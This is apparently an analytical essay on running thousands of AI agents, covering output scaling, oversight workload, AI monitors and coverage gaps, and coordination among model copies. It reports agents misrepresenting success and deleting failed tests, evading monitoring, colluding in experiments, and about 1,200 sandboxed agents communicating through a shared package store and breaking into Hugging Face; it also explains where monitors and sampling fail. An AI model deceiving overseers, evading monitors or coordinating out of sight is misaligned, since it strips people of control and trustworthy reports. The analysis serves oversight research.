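The biggest team so far worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, always stay smooth in three dimensions. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that solutions can break down. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the company ran up to 10,000 agents on an unreleased model and got the result in 88 hours. Formal verification took another 17 hours.

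The Fermat teams followed a route that mathematicians had known since the 1990s, but nobody had a route for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI therefore had groups of agents pursue different lines of reasoning, while its researchers passed useful ideas between the groups. These researchers did some of the coordinating that the lead agent and the database did for the 1,000-agent Fermat team.

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so the results of large teams are harder to judge. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. A month later its function was still unknown. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen,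 calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If so, the run is weaker evidence of what 950 agents can find on their own.

A database search is easy to divide because each agent can take a different part. So was an OpenAI project in which thousands of agents analysed data on millions of mouse brain cells. The analysis took 32 minutes and turned up possible clues about neurodegenerative disease, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*.

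Software teams tend to have far fewer agents running at once. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, and it produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

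Anthropic has also described hundreds of agents translating about 750,000 lines of the Bun software from one programming language to another in 11 days. Two reviewing agents checked each file, and the existing test suite gave the team an outside standard for judging success, much as Lean did for the mathematicians. TinyFish, an AI company, notes that each run could start up to 1,000 sub-agents but had only 16 running at any moment. For a run that started 1,000, counting the agents started would overstate the number running at once about sixtyfold.

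### How output grows with the number of copies

A company can give every copy the same problem or give each one a different part of it.

Suppose that every agent attempts the whole problem independently and has a probability *p* of solving it. All *N* agents fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one success is

*1 − (1 − p)^N*

If one agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem, ten agents have a 9.6% chance between them, 100 have a 63% chance, and 1,000 are almost certain to solve it. If one agent would solve the problem only once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 agents have a 9.5% chance and 10,000 have a 63% chance.

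These figures are useful only if somebody can find the correct answer among the failures. Lean checks formal proofs automatically. In a field where experts need weeks to assess each candidate, 10,000 attempts might produce a correct answer that nobody finds.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of one model are not, because the copies share the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model can solve a problem, in which case each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, and an 80% chance that it can't. The average attempt still has a 1% chance of success. But the chance that at least one of 100 agents succeeds is now about 20% instead of 63%, and adding 10,000 more agents makes almost no difference. Assigning different lines of reasoning to different groups, as OpenAI did, may help by making the attempts less alike.

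If the agents divide the work, a common approximation is

*output ∝ N^λ*

If λ = 1, twice as many agents do twice as much, but if λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many agents do only ten times as much, so each unit of output takes ten times as much agent time. Economists use the same exponent in models of human research. One reason it can be below 1 is that researchers duplicate one another's work, which the growth economist Charles Jones calls the "stepping on toes" effect.

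The Fermat runs show how hard λ is to measure. If the August team had 50 agents, the later team was 20 times as large and nine times as fast, which gives a λ of about 0.74. That figure is too high because some of the speedup came from a better model and ready-made lemmas. Comparing only the teams' writing speeds gives 0.37, but this assumes that every token is equally useful.

Duplication alone would explain only a small loss. If 50 agents waste a fifth of their output by repeating one another, λ is still about 0.94. Waiting can reduce output much more. If 5% of a project consists of steps that have to happen one after another, even unlimited agents could finish it no more than 20 times as fast as one agent, and 1,000 agents would already be 19.6 times as fast. A constant λ implies no such limit, so a value measured on teams of 10 to 100 agents may greatly overstate the speedup for teams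 of 10,000.

### Experiments on team size

Companies choose which projects to showcase, and failures get less publicity, so controlled comparisons show the typical effect of adding agents better. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google, MIT and elsewhere compared single agents with four kinds of team. They tested 180 combinations of model, team design and benchmark, keeping tools and token budgets equal.

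The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can look into separate questions at the same time, a team with a central coordinator performed 80.9% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Agents that worked without consulting one another amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a coordinator.

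Equal token budgets make this a hard test for teams, because each added agent leaves fewer tokens for the others, and messages between agents use some of what remains. A company that adds agents normally adds tokens too, so it could gain from a larger team even on tasks where Kim and colleagues found a loss. The models they tested are also well behind today's.

They also found that adding agents brought little benefit, or did harm, once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. A better model might therefore make a team unnecessary for work that used to need one, but it might also make teams useful for harder work.

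Newer models still have trouble working together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. Agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and answers, but struggle as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. That fits the Fermat project, where the agents' early collaboration broke down but later teams succeeded with either a shared graph of tasks or a lead who assigned them.

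Some companies use very little division of labour. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, November 2026) recounts an event at which David Cramer of the software company Sentry described an agent called Junior that does nearly every job there and contributes more code changes than any employee. Cramer advised against giving agents separate roles. Clement Pang, who builds software for running many agents, said that parallel work is still worthwhile when it consists of small, clear tasks, such as adapting an app for other languages.

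Junior would be a single entry in a register, but anyone at Sentry can give it work, so it presumably has many sessions open at busy times. Sentry does without the team structure but may still need many instances.

Cramer also said that human attention had become the limiting factor. According to Wroblewski's notes, the software company Intercom found that about 60% of its token spending went on agents repeatedly checking the status of proposed code changes. Adding agents to such a system would mostly add more checking. Both Junior and Pang's software instead wake an agent when something has happened.

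### Hundreds of results from single agents

A month after the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI published 372 results that solve or make substantial progress on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to the company, a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. The results include a solution to the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Lean has verified many of the proofs.

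*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates that the computing power for solving Navier–Stokes cost about $2.7 million, roughly 24,000 times the average of about $110 for nine other problems that AI has solved. Translating a solution into Lean cost more than finding it, at an average of $940 across 49 problems. Binder calls the estimates highly uncertain because the companies publish little of the relevant data. The estimates also cover only successful attempts, so a company that tries many problems and solves a few would pay more for each solution.

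These results are strong evidence that hard intellectual work doesn't generally need a large team, but they don't show that the Navier–Stokes team was wasteful. The problems that one agent can solve are likely to be the easier ones for the model, even if people had failed to solve them for decades, and Navier–Stokes may have needed the larger search. OpenAI could test this by giving the problem to single agents running the same model.

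The number of instances can also matter when each result comes from one agent. Solving 372 problems one at a time would take far longer than working on them all at once. Separate problems need almost no coordination, so λ should be close to 1 until the company runs short of chips or good problems. Many agents might also try the same problem. If 100 did and one succeeded, the solution would still come from a single agent and a single prompt, so the chance of success per attempt is as important as the number of solutions.

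Anthropic's researchers also had a small team of agents formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem, a major result in number theory, in three days. They used three personal Claude subscriptions and the Prove2Me platform.

### Why AI research may gain less from extra copies

Mathematics suits large teams unusually well because agents need little besides tokens and enough processing power to check their proofs. AI research also needs experiments, many of which involve training models on chips that could otherwise run agents.

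Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, not of researchers. It cites a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would go about five times faster with ten times the computing power. A company that used its training chips to run millions of AI researchers would have no chips left to test their ideas. The magazine concludes that it makes sense to run no copies at all unless their ideas are better than those of the best humans.

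That conclusion goes too far. Researchers also write code, fix faults and analyse results, and agents can take over this work even if their ideas are ordinary. Emberson found that OpenAI's researchers were roughly doubling their use of coding agents every month, which would be odd if the chips were always more useful for experiments. But the trade-off is real, and a simple model gives a rough estimate of its size.

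Let the speed of research be proportional to *N*^α × *E*^β, where *N* is the number of AI researchers and *E* is the computing power for experiments. If a company has a fixed number of chips to divide between the two, research goes fastest when

*computing power for researchers ÷ computing power for experiments = α ÷ β*

At that point, moving a few chips from one use to the other makes no difference to the speed.

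Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 has a split of 6% to 35%, a ratio of about 0.17. The Gemini researcher's guess suggests that β is about 0.7, since 10^0.7 is about 5. If Dean's split is the best one, α is about 0.12 (0.17 × 0.7). Ten times as many AI researchers would then speed up research by only about a third, unless the company also found more computing power for experiments.

Both inputs are rough, since one is a remark by a single researcher and the other is a forecast. The model also treats all AI researchers as equally good. If one with better judgement could learn as much from an experiment using half the computing power, that would have the same effect as doubling *E* and make research about 60% faster. By these numbers, the better judgement would speed up research more than a tenfold increase in the number of copies.

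## How the work of oversight grows with the number of instances

Running more instances makes more work for supervisors, even when it adds little to output. If people check every instance themselves, ten times as many instances need about ten times as many supervisors. To avoid that, a company can have people review only a sample of the work, or only what seems wrong, or it can hand most of the checking to other AI systems. One person can then cover many more instances, but will miss some problems that close supervision would have caught.

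### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called *fan-out*, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level (neglect time) and how long a person then needs to get it going properly again (interaction time). Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the formula as

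*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

The number of robots one person can oversee is the time each robot can work alone divided by the time it then needs attention, plus 1 for the first robot. If each robot can work alone for 15 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, the person can attend to three others while the first works alone, for a total of four. Olsen and Goodrich get the same answer from the share of the person's time that each robot takes up, since a robot that needs 5 minutes in every 20 takes up a quarter of that time and four robots take up all of it.

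The formula also applies to coding agents. In Zhu and colleagues' data, an agent took an average of 4.3 minutes to handle a request. A developer who needs two minutes to read the result and write the next request can keep about three agents busy. For one person to supervise 1,000 agents, spending five minutes on each, every agent would have to work unattended for 83 hours at a time.

The work of oversight depends on the agents' speed as much as on their number. If an agent can work alone for an hour and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can supervise 13 of them, a fan-out of 13. If the same agent ran ten times as fast, it would need help after six minutes, and the fan-out would drop to about 2. The person would still spend five minutes on the same amount of work, so running fewer but faster copies saves no supervision per unit of work.

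Crandall and colleagues present the formula as an upper bound. It assumes that the robots are identical and that the performance of one doesn't depend on the others. For a mixed team, they require that each robot can wait while the person deals with all the rest. Suppose six agents each need five minutes of attention, and five of them can work alone for an hour but the sixth only for 15 minutes. The other five take 25 minutes, so the team fails the test because of one agent. (In practice the person could go back to the difficult agent between visits to the others, so the test is stricter than it needs to be.)

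Interaction time also tends to grow with the size of the team. Olsen and Goodrich point out that the operator has to remember what every robot is doing, and short-term memory holds only a few items. Crandall and colleagues add that a robot's performance may keep falling after the operator switches to it, while the operator works out what has happened since the last visit.

In real systems, the ratio of operators to robots has ranged from two or three operators for one robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots. The ratio depends heavily on how the person controls the robot. In an experiment that Olsen and Goodrich describe, people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot remotely. They completed many more problems and drove slightly better when the control scheme was more autonomous.

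Interaction time is hard to measure directly because most of the effort is thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measured how long robots stayed active and how many a person could run, then used the formula to calculate the effort per robot.

In a more recent study, *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), the two most common models both overestimated fan-out. The paper splits neglect time into the time a robot can manage by itself and the time a person believes it can. Olsen and Goodrich had already noticed that people who don't trust a robot step in much sooner. With AI agents, trusting them too much is probably the worse mistake. Someone who does so can run a great many at once, but only by leaving some alone after they have gone wrong.

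### Whether people can follow more than ten agents

Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that humans can oversee only a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten", and that no person or group of people could keep track of more. He gives no data for this number, which he uses to argue for outlawing large swarms.

By the fan-out formula, a limit of ten means that each agent can work alone for nine times as long as a check takes, or 45 minutes if a check takes five. A limit of ten seems about right for someone closely directing coding agents, and few people try to run that many. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of people who use OpenAI's Codex manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers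 use coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions. Neither source tests how many agents a person could follow, and people may run only a few because they have no more work to hand out.

The limit is also rising as agents improve. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimates of how often agents complete research tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These figures don't convert directly into neglect time, because an agent may do three hours of human work in twenty minutes. They also average over very different kinds of work. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users,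 so one person could presumably look after far more agents doing the first job.

An overseer who tries to read everything agents write cannot keep up with even one. Each agent in the 1,000-agent Fermat run wrote about 19 tokens a second on average, and people read about 5.3. Reading everything as it was written would take nearly four people for one agent and about 3,700 for the whole team. People who use agents heavily have almost certainly stopped reading most of the output. Johnston and colleagues report that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and that the increase in legal roles was 13-fold.

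One person can be confident that a proof produced by 1,000 agents is correct, without reading any of it, because Lean checks every step. Lean can't check whether the agents behaved acceptably while producing it, so Anthropic screened and reviewed their actions separately.

Davenport's claim about groups of people is harder to defend. A hundred people could follow 1,000 agents if each took ten, provided the agents worked on separate tasks. That would be expensive, but it's an ordinary management structure. Oversight becomes difficult when agents affect one another. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while 1,000 form 499,500. A supervisor who sees only ten agents may miss a problem between their team and another. Assigning agents to work separately may not stop them from interacting, since the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face were supposed to be working individually.

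Ten is a fair guess at how many agents one person can direct when the agents' work keeps changing. It is much too low as a general limit on oversight, because a supervisor can oversee more agents by waiting for an automated monitor to raise an alarm.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose that 1,000 agents each take 60 actions an hour, and that an automated monitor checks every action and wrongly flags 0.1% of them. That makes 60 false alarms an hour. If a person needs five minutes to look into each one, they take up five hours of work every hour, so the company needs five reviewers:

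*reviewers = agents × actions per hour × false-alarm rate × hours per alarm*

If each agent takes 60 actions an hour, the company needs five reviewers for 1,000 agents and fifty for 10,000. This is Little's law applied to alarms instead of sessions. The formula multiplies the number of agents by their speed, so 100 agents taking 600 actions an hour would also need five reviewers.

Each reviewer covers 200 agents, twenty times Davenport's limit, because an agent sets off a false alarm only about once every 17 hours. But the reviewer depends entirely on the monitor to detect anything that happens between alarms.

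Five is also the minimum. Alarms arrive unevenly, and if reviewers have no slack, the queue grows without limit. A common rule of thumb is to add about the square root of the minimum, which gives seven reviewers for 1,000 agents and 57 for 10,000. The larger operation needs slightly fewer reviewers per agent because busy and quiet moments partly cancel out. Keeping seven reviewers on duty around the clock takes about 30 full-time employees, and keeping 57 takes about 240.

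Reviewers would spend most of this effort on false alarms. Suppose that one action in 100,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions. The 1,000 agents then produce about one real alarm every two hours and 60 false ones every hour, so only one alarm in 112 is real. This ratio doesn't change with the number of agents. Reviewers who see more than a hundred false alarms for each real one may well start dismissing alarms without checking them properly.

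To keep the staff at five, a company has to cut the false-alarm rate as fast as the number of agents rises. The rate would have to be one in 10,000 for 10,000 agents and one in a million for a million agents. The company can always lower the rate by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor then misses more real problems, so reducing both kinds of error requires a better monitor.

Real problems can also be common enough to keep reviewers busy. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in around 2% of them and evaded monitoring in around 2%, though the two groups may overlap. In one case the agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. If each of the 1,000 agents finishes two sessions an hour,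 a 2% rate means 40 misleading reports an hour. Checking them at five minutes each would take more than three reviewers, even if the monitor never raised a false alarm. When a fault is that common, correcting the model or its instructions makes more sense than investigating every case.

A monitor can also judge whole sessions instead of single actions. It then makes 2,000 judgements an hour instead of 60,000, and the same error rate produces two false alarms an hour. Each alarm would take longer to investigate, and by then the agent may already have done the damage.

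### What a sample of sessions can reveal

A company that can't review every session may review a random sample. If reviewers read 1% of sessions, they have a 1% chance of catching any particular bad one. But if there are 100 bad sessions, the chance of catching at least one is

*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%*

Sampling therefore works well for finding a widespread fault, but not for stopping a single disaster. Even when reviewers find the fault, they will usually have seen only one or two of the 100 bad sessions.

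The effect of scale depends on whether the company reads a fixed share of sessions or a fixed number. The table is based on the assumptions that one session in 10,000 goes badly wrong and that reviewers recognise every bad session they read.

| Sessions | Bad sessions | Chance of finding at least one if people read 1% | Chance if people read 1,000 sessions | Bad sessions missed if people read 1% |
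|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1% | 10% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| 1 million | 100 | 63% | 10% | 99 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% | 990 |

If people read a fixed share of sessions, growth makes the fault much easier to discover, but only because they read more. If they read a fixed number, the chance of discovering it stays at about 10% however many sessions there are, while the number of bad sessions keeps rising.

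A company that wants to know how often its agents misbehave doesn't need a larger sample just because it runs more of them. If a fault occurs in 2% of sessions, a random sample of about 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one example, whether the company ran ten thousand sessions that day or ten million. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 sessions, the company needs a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance, which would take 2,500 hours to read at five minutes per session.

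The number of instances matters most for very rare faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million sessions. Someone who starts ten sessions a day would wait about 270 years on average to see it. The service in the first section's worked example starts 2.88 million sessions a day, so the fault would occur there about three times a day. Testing before release would probably miss it, since even a million test sessions would have a 37% chance of not showing it.

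Copies of a model share their faults, which gives them one advantage over an equally large human workforce. Reviewers who find a fault in one session know what to look for in the others. A company that finds one agent deleting failed tests can search all its records for the same behaviour, and a correction to the model applies to every copy.

Reviewers can also find more problems than random sampling would by choosing sessions that are more likely to contain them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looked for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, so reviewers who read them find about twice as many violations for the same effort. The method relies on a user's reactions, so it can't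 pick out sessions in which an agent works on its own.

### When AI systems do the monitoring

AI monitors remove the most obvious limit on oversight, because their capacity grows with computing power. If monitoring an agent takes 5% as much computing power as running it, monitoring adds 5% whether a company runs ten agents or ten million. A company that can afford the extra agents can normally afford to monitor them.

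In the OpenAI project, reasoning models reviewed millions of ChatGPT conversations in several languages and judged whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong. They also grouped similar problems, so people could look at patterns instead of single conversations. Users seem to have missed some of the faults.

Sheahan compared three OpenAI models as judges and found that GPT-5 outperformed the older o3, which outperformed the still older o1. The stronger judges found more of the real problems, raised fewer false alarms, and rated severity more like human experts did. Letting a judge think for longer also helped, but less than using a stronger model. Sheahan concludes that even fairly recent leading models had not been good enough for this kind of audit.

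Bad behaviour was more common in the test set than in normal use, which makes the judges easier to compare but makes all of them look better than they would in normal use. When real problems are rare, a judge with the same error rate raises many more false alarms for each real one, as in the example above, where only one alarm in 112 was real.

People still have to deal with whatever the monitors pass on. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers before a human response: first activation probes, which look for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity, then a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

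Layers like these can reduce the human workload. With 10,000 agents, the monitor in the earlier example raises 600 false alarms an hour, enough to occupy fifty reviewers. If a second AI system checks each alarm and correctly dismisses 95% of the false ones, 30 an hour remain, which three reviewers can handle. But each layer can also dismiss a real problem. If each layer passes on 90% of the real problems it sees, and the layers' mistakes are unrelated, 81% of real problems reach a person after two layers and 66% after four.

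### Errors that models share

Adding monitors helps most when they make different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 10% of problems and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of problems get past both. If they always miss the same problems, 10% still get past both.

Language models make very similar errors, even when they come from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. A correlation of 0 would mean that the models' errors were unrelated, and 1 that they rose and fell exactly together. The average was 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of the answers might have been in the models' training data, but removing the suspect questions raised the average slightly, to 0.78.

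Statistics gives a simple measure of how much this matters. If *n* judges are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging their judgements is as good as averaging

*n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth 1.2 independent judges and 1,000 models are worth 1.3. With 0.2, in the middle of the human range, three people are worth 2.1 and 1,000 are worth 5. Computing power can buy any number of AI monitors, but if their errors are this similar, almost all the benefit comes from the first.

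The same problem can arise between a monitor and the agent it checks. Suppose each misjudges 10% of situations. If their errors were unrelated, the monitor would miss 10% of the agent's mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, it would miss 28%, and at a correlation of 0.77 it would miss 79%.

The true figure for monitoring is probably lower. Spotting a mistake is often easier than avoiding it, and a monitor may have information that the agent lacked, such as test results. Forecasting also exaggerates how alike the models are, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who sensibly gave it a low probability is wrong together. That applies to people as well, but their forecasts vary more, which lowers the correlation. The human range also comes from a different study.

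*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong, so models don't count as similar just because both answer correctly. Errors were more similar when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and when both were accurate. Part of the similarity between accurate models may be harmless, since some wrong answers are closer to the truth and accurate models may pick those more often.

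A stronger monitor misses fewer problems, but those it does miss are more likely to be ones a strong agent also gets wrong. This overlap is probably greatest when the monitor is a copy of the agent's own model. A monitor from another developer should do somewhat better, although the correlation of 0.77 was between models from three different companies. A monitor that uses different evidence may help more. OpenAI's activation probes, for instance, use the model's internal activity instead of its text, so they could catch a problem that any model reading the transcript would miss.

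### How much activity the monitors cover

A monitor can catch problems only in the sessions it covers. OpenAI has published more about its coverage than most companies, and the figures vary with the kind of traffic. In March 2026, the company said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic was unmonitored, according to IT Brief Australia. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of agent traffic on one internal channel and 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring in July, according to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026). By late October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from trial and error) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

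A monitor can review no more than the share eligible for monitoring. If problems are equally common in what it reviews and what it doesn't, a monitor that catches 90% of the problems in what it reviews would catch 89% of all problems at 99.2% coverage, but only 68% at 75% coverage.

Even a small gap in monitoring also leaves many sessions unmonitored when the fleet is large. With 60,000 sessions running, a gap of 0.8% leaves 480 unmonitored and a gap of 25% leaves 15,000. If the fleet grows tenfold, the gap has to shrink to a tenth of its size to keep the number of unmonitored sessions constant.

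The unmonitored sessions are also unlikely to resemble the monitored ones. The monitoring gap that OpenAI described in March was mainly in custom-built or local set-ups. Reading more of the monitored sessions wouldn't show what the agents in those set-ups were doing, so the company would have to find the set-ups and connect them to its monitoring.

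## How copies of one model coordinate

Instances that nobody is watching can do more damage if they act together. Copies of one model can coordinate by communicating, or they can make the same choices without any contact because they share weights and face similar situations. Keeping them apart prevents communication, but they can still make the same choices.

Economists expect conspiracies among firms to break down as more firms join. Several of their reasons apply only weakly to copies of a model. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together for days, although the company had meant to isolate them.

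### Acting alike without contact

A model's weights determine how likely it is to take each action in a given context, so two instances with similar contexts are about equally likely to take any given action. Serving software usually picks each token partly at random, so the two may still act differently, but across many instances the share that takes an action will be close to its probability. If a model cheats on 5% of impossible tasks, about 500 of 10,000 instances given one such task each will cheat, without any of them suggesting it to another.

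This parallel behaviour becomes coordination when copies benefit from matching each other's choices. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place. Many chose Grand Central Station. Copies of a model should be better at this than strangers, since whatever stands out to one probably stands out to the others. The chance that two copies match is the sum of the squared probabilities of the options. Two copies match 10% of the time if the model chooses evenly among ten places, and about 81% of the time if it picks one of the ten 90% of the time.

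Copies that have no contact with each other can't easily divide up work, because nothing assigns each one a part. They also can't share what they discover.

### Communicating

Communication starts when one instance writes something where another can read it. The second instance has to notice the text, recognise it as a message and reply. Over repeated exchanges, the instances can settle on conventions, such as names and a format for requests, and one instance's requests can then change what another does.

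Communication between instances makes rare discoveries much more valuable. Suppose each instance has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding some useful trick. Among 1,200 instances, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70%. A shared message board then lets all 1,200 use the trick, instead of only those that found it.

A board also needs only one connection per agent, while connecting every pair of *N* agents directly would take *N*(*N* − 1)/2 connections, or 719,400 for 1,200 agents. But the total amount of reading still grows with the square of the group's size. If 1,200 agents each post 50 messages, the board holds 60,000, and it would take 72 million readings for every agent to see them all. A large group therefore needs ways to ignore most messages, such as mailboxes, topics or coordinators.

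### Why large cartels fail, and whether copies differ

George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) argues that a cartel lasts only if its members can catch cheats. All the members gain from keeping prices high, but each can gain more by secretly undercutting the rest. Cheating gets harder to catch as the number of sellers rises.

A textbook model that economists developed later shows how the temptation grows. Suppose *N* equal firms share a profit of 1 each year. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If a profit of 1 next year is worth δ today, colluding pays only when

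*δ ≥ 1 − 1/N*

δ must be at least 0.5 with two firms, at least 0.9 with ten, and more than 0.999 with 1,200, a threshold almost no business could meet.

The model assumes that each firm cares only about its own profit. If each member also gives the others' profits a weight *w* compared with its own, the condition becomes

*δ ≥ (1 − 1/N) × (1 − w)*

When *w* is 0.5, a million members need a δ of about 0.5, the same as two selfish firms. When *w* is 1, nobody gains by cheating and the size of the group makes no difference. So the number of copies matters much less if they care about one another's success.

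Sharing weights doesn't guarantee that copies of a model will coordinate. If one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller, their instructions give them opposing interests. Agents with separate tasks fall between cooperation and conflict, because one agent's success usually doesn't hurt the others.

Copies may also have an unusual reason not to defect, since a copy that decides to defect has some reason to expect that the others, reasoning the same way, will defect too. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If a copy treats its own choice as evidence of the other's, cooperating has the higher expected score once the chance that both choose the same way exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because neither choice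 causes the other. Whether a model follows it depends on its training.

Policing their own group is no easier for copies than for firms, and may be harder because one copy can easily pose as another. But a group whose members have little temptation to cheat needs little policing. A larger group is still easier for outsiders to detect, because each additional member leaves traces and could confess. This holds only if somebody follows up the traces and members are willing to confess.

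Copies probably differ most from firms in how easily they can communicate. Executives in a cartel have to arrange secret meetings, whereas copies can write to a shared message board in seconds. Their shared training also helps them understand very short messages.

### Experiments on cooperation and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three problems: failures to cooperate despite shared goals, conflicts between agents with different goals, and collusion, meaning cooperation that people don't want. In one of the paper's experiments, AI drivers all had the goal of letting an emergency vehicle through. Those trained on different countries' road conventions usually failed to clear the way, while those without that specialised training rarely failed. Further training can therefore remove some of the advantage of starting from the same model.

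The clearest evidence that collusion weakens as the number of participants grows comes from simple pricing programs, not language models. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let identical learning programs set prices without communicating. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is a monopoly's, two programs reached 85%, three 64% and four 56%. Each program maximised its own profit, so the decline is what the cartel model predicts when *w* is zero.

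Copies of a language model don't always cooperate, and whether they do evidently depends partly on the model. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues had five copies of a model share a resource such as a fishery. With most models, the copies soon exhausted it, and they did worse when they couldn't talk. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) compared groups that each consisted of copies of one model. Agents could give away resources that were worth more to the recipient than to the giver. Over successive generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents gave more, while GPT-4o agents remained uncooperative.

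Better models also seem able to agree in larger groups. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) asked copies of a model to settle on one of two arbitrary options, showing each copy what the others had chosen. Groups above a certain size failed to agree, and that size rose steeply with the model's language ability.

All these models are far less capable than those of late 2026, and most of the groups were small. In Anthropic's more recent experiments, Claude agents sometimes colluded and sometimes failed to coordinate. The largest known case of unwanted cooperation occurred outside an experiment.

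### How 1,200 isolated agents found one another

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a given software flaw to break into a program. To prove that it has broken in, an agent must retrieve a piece of data known as a flag. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the subsequent attack for METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

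Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, so agents with different assignments had the same problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

The sandboxes also shared an internal store of software packages. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

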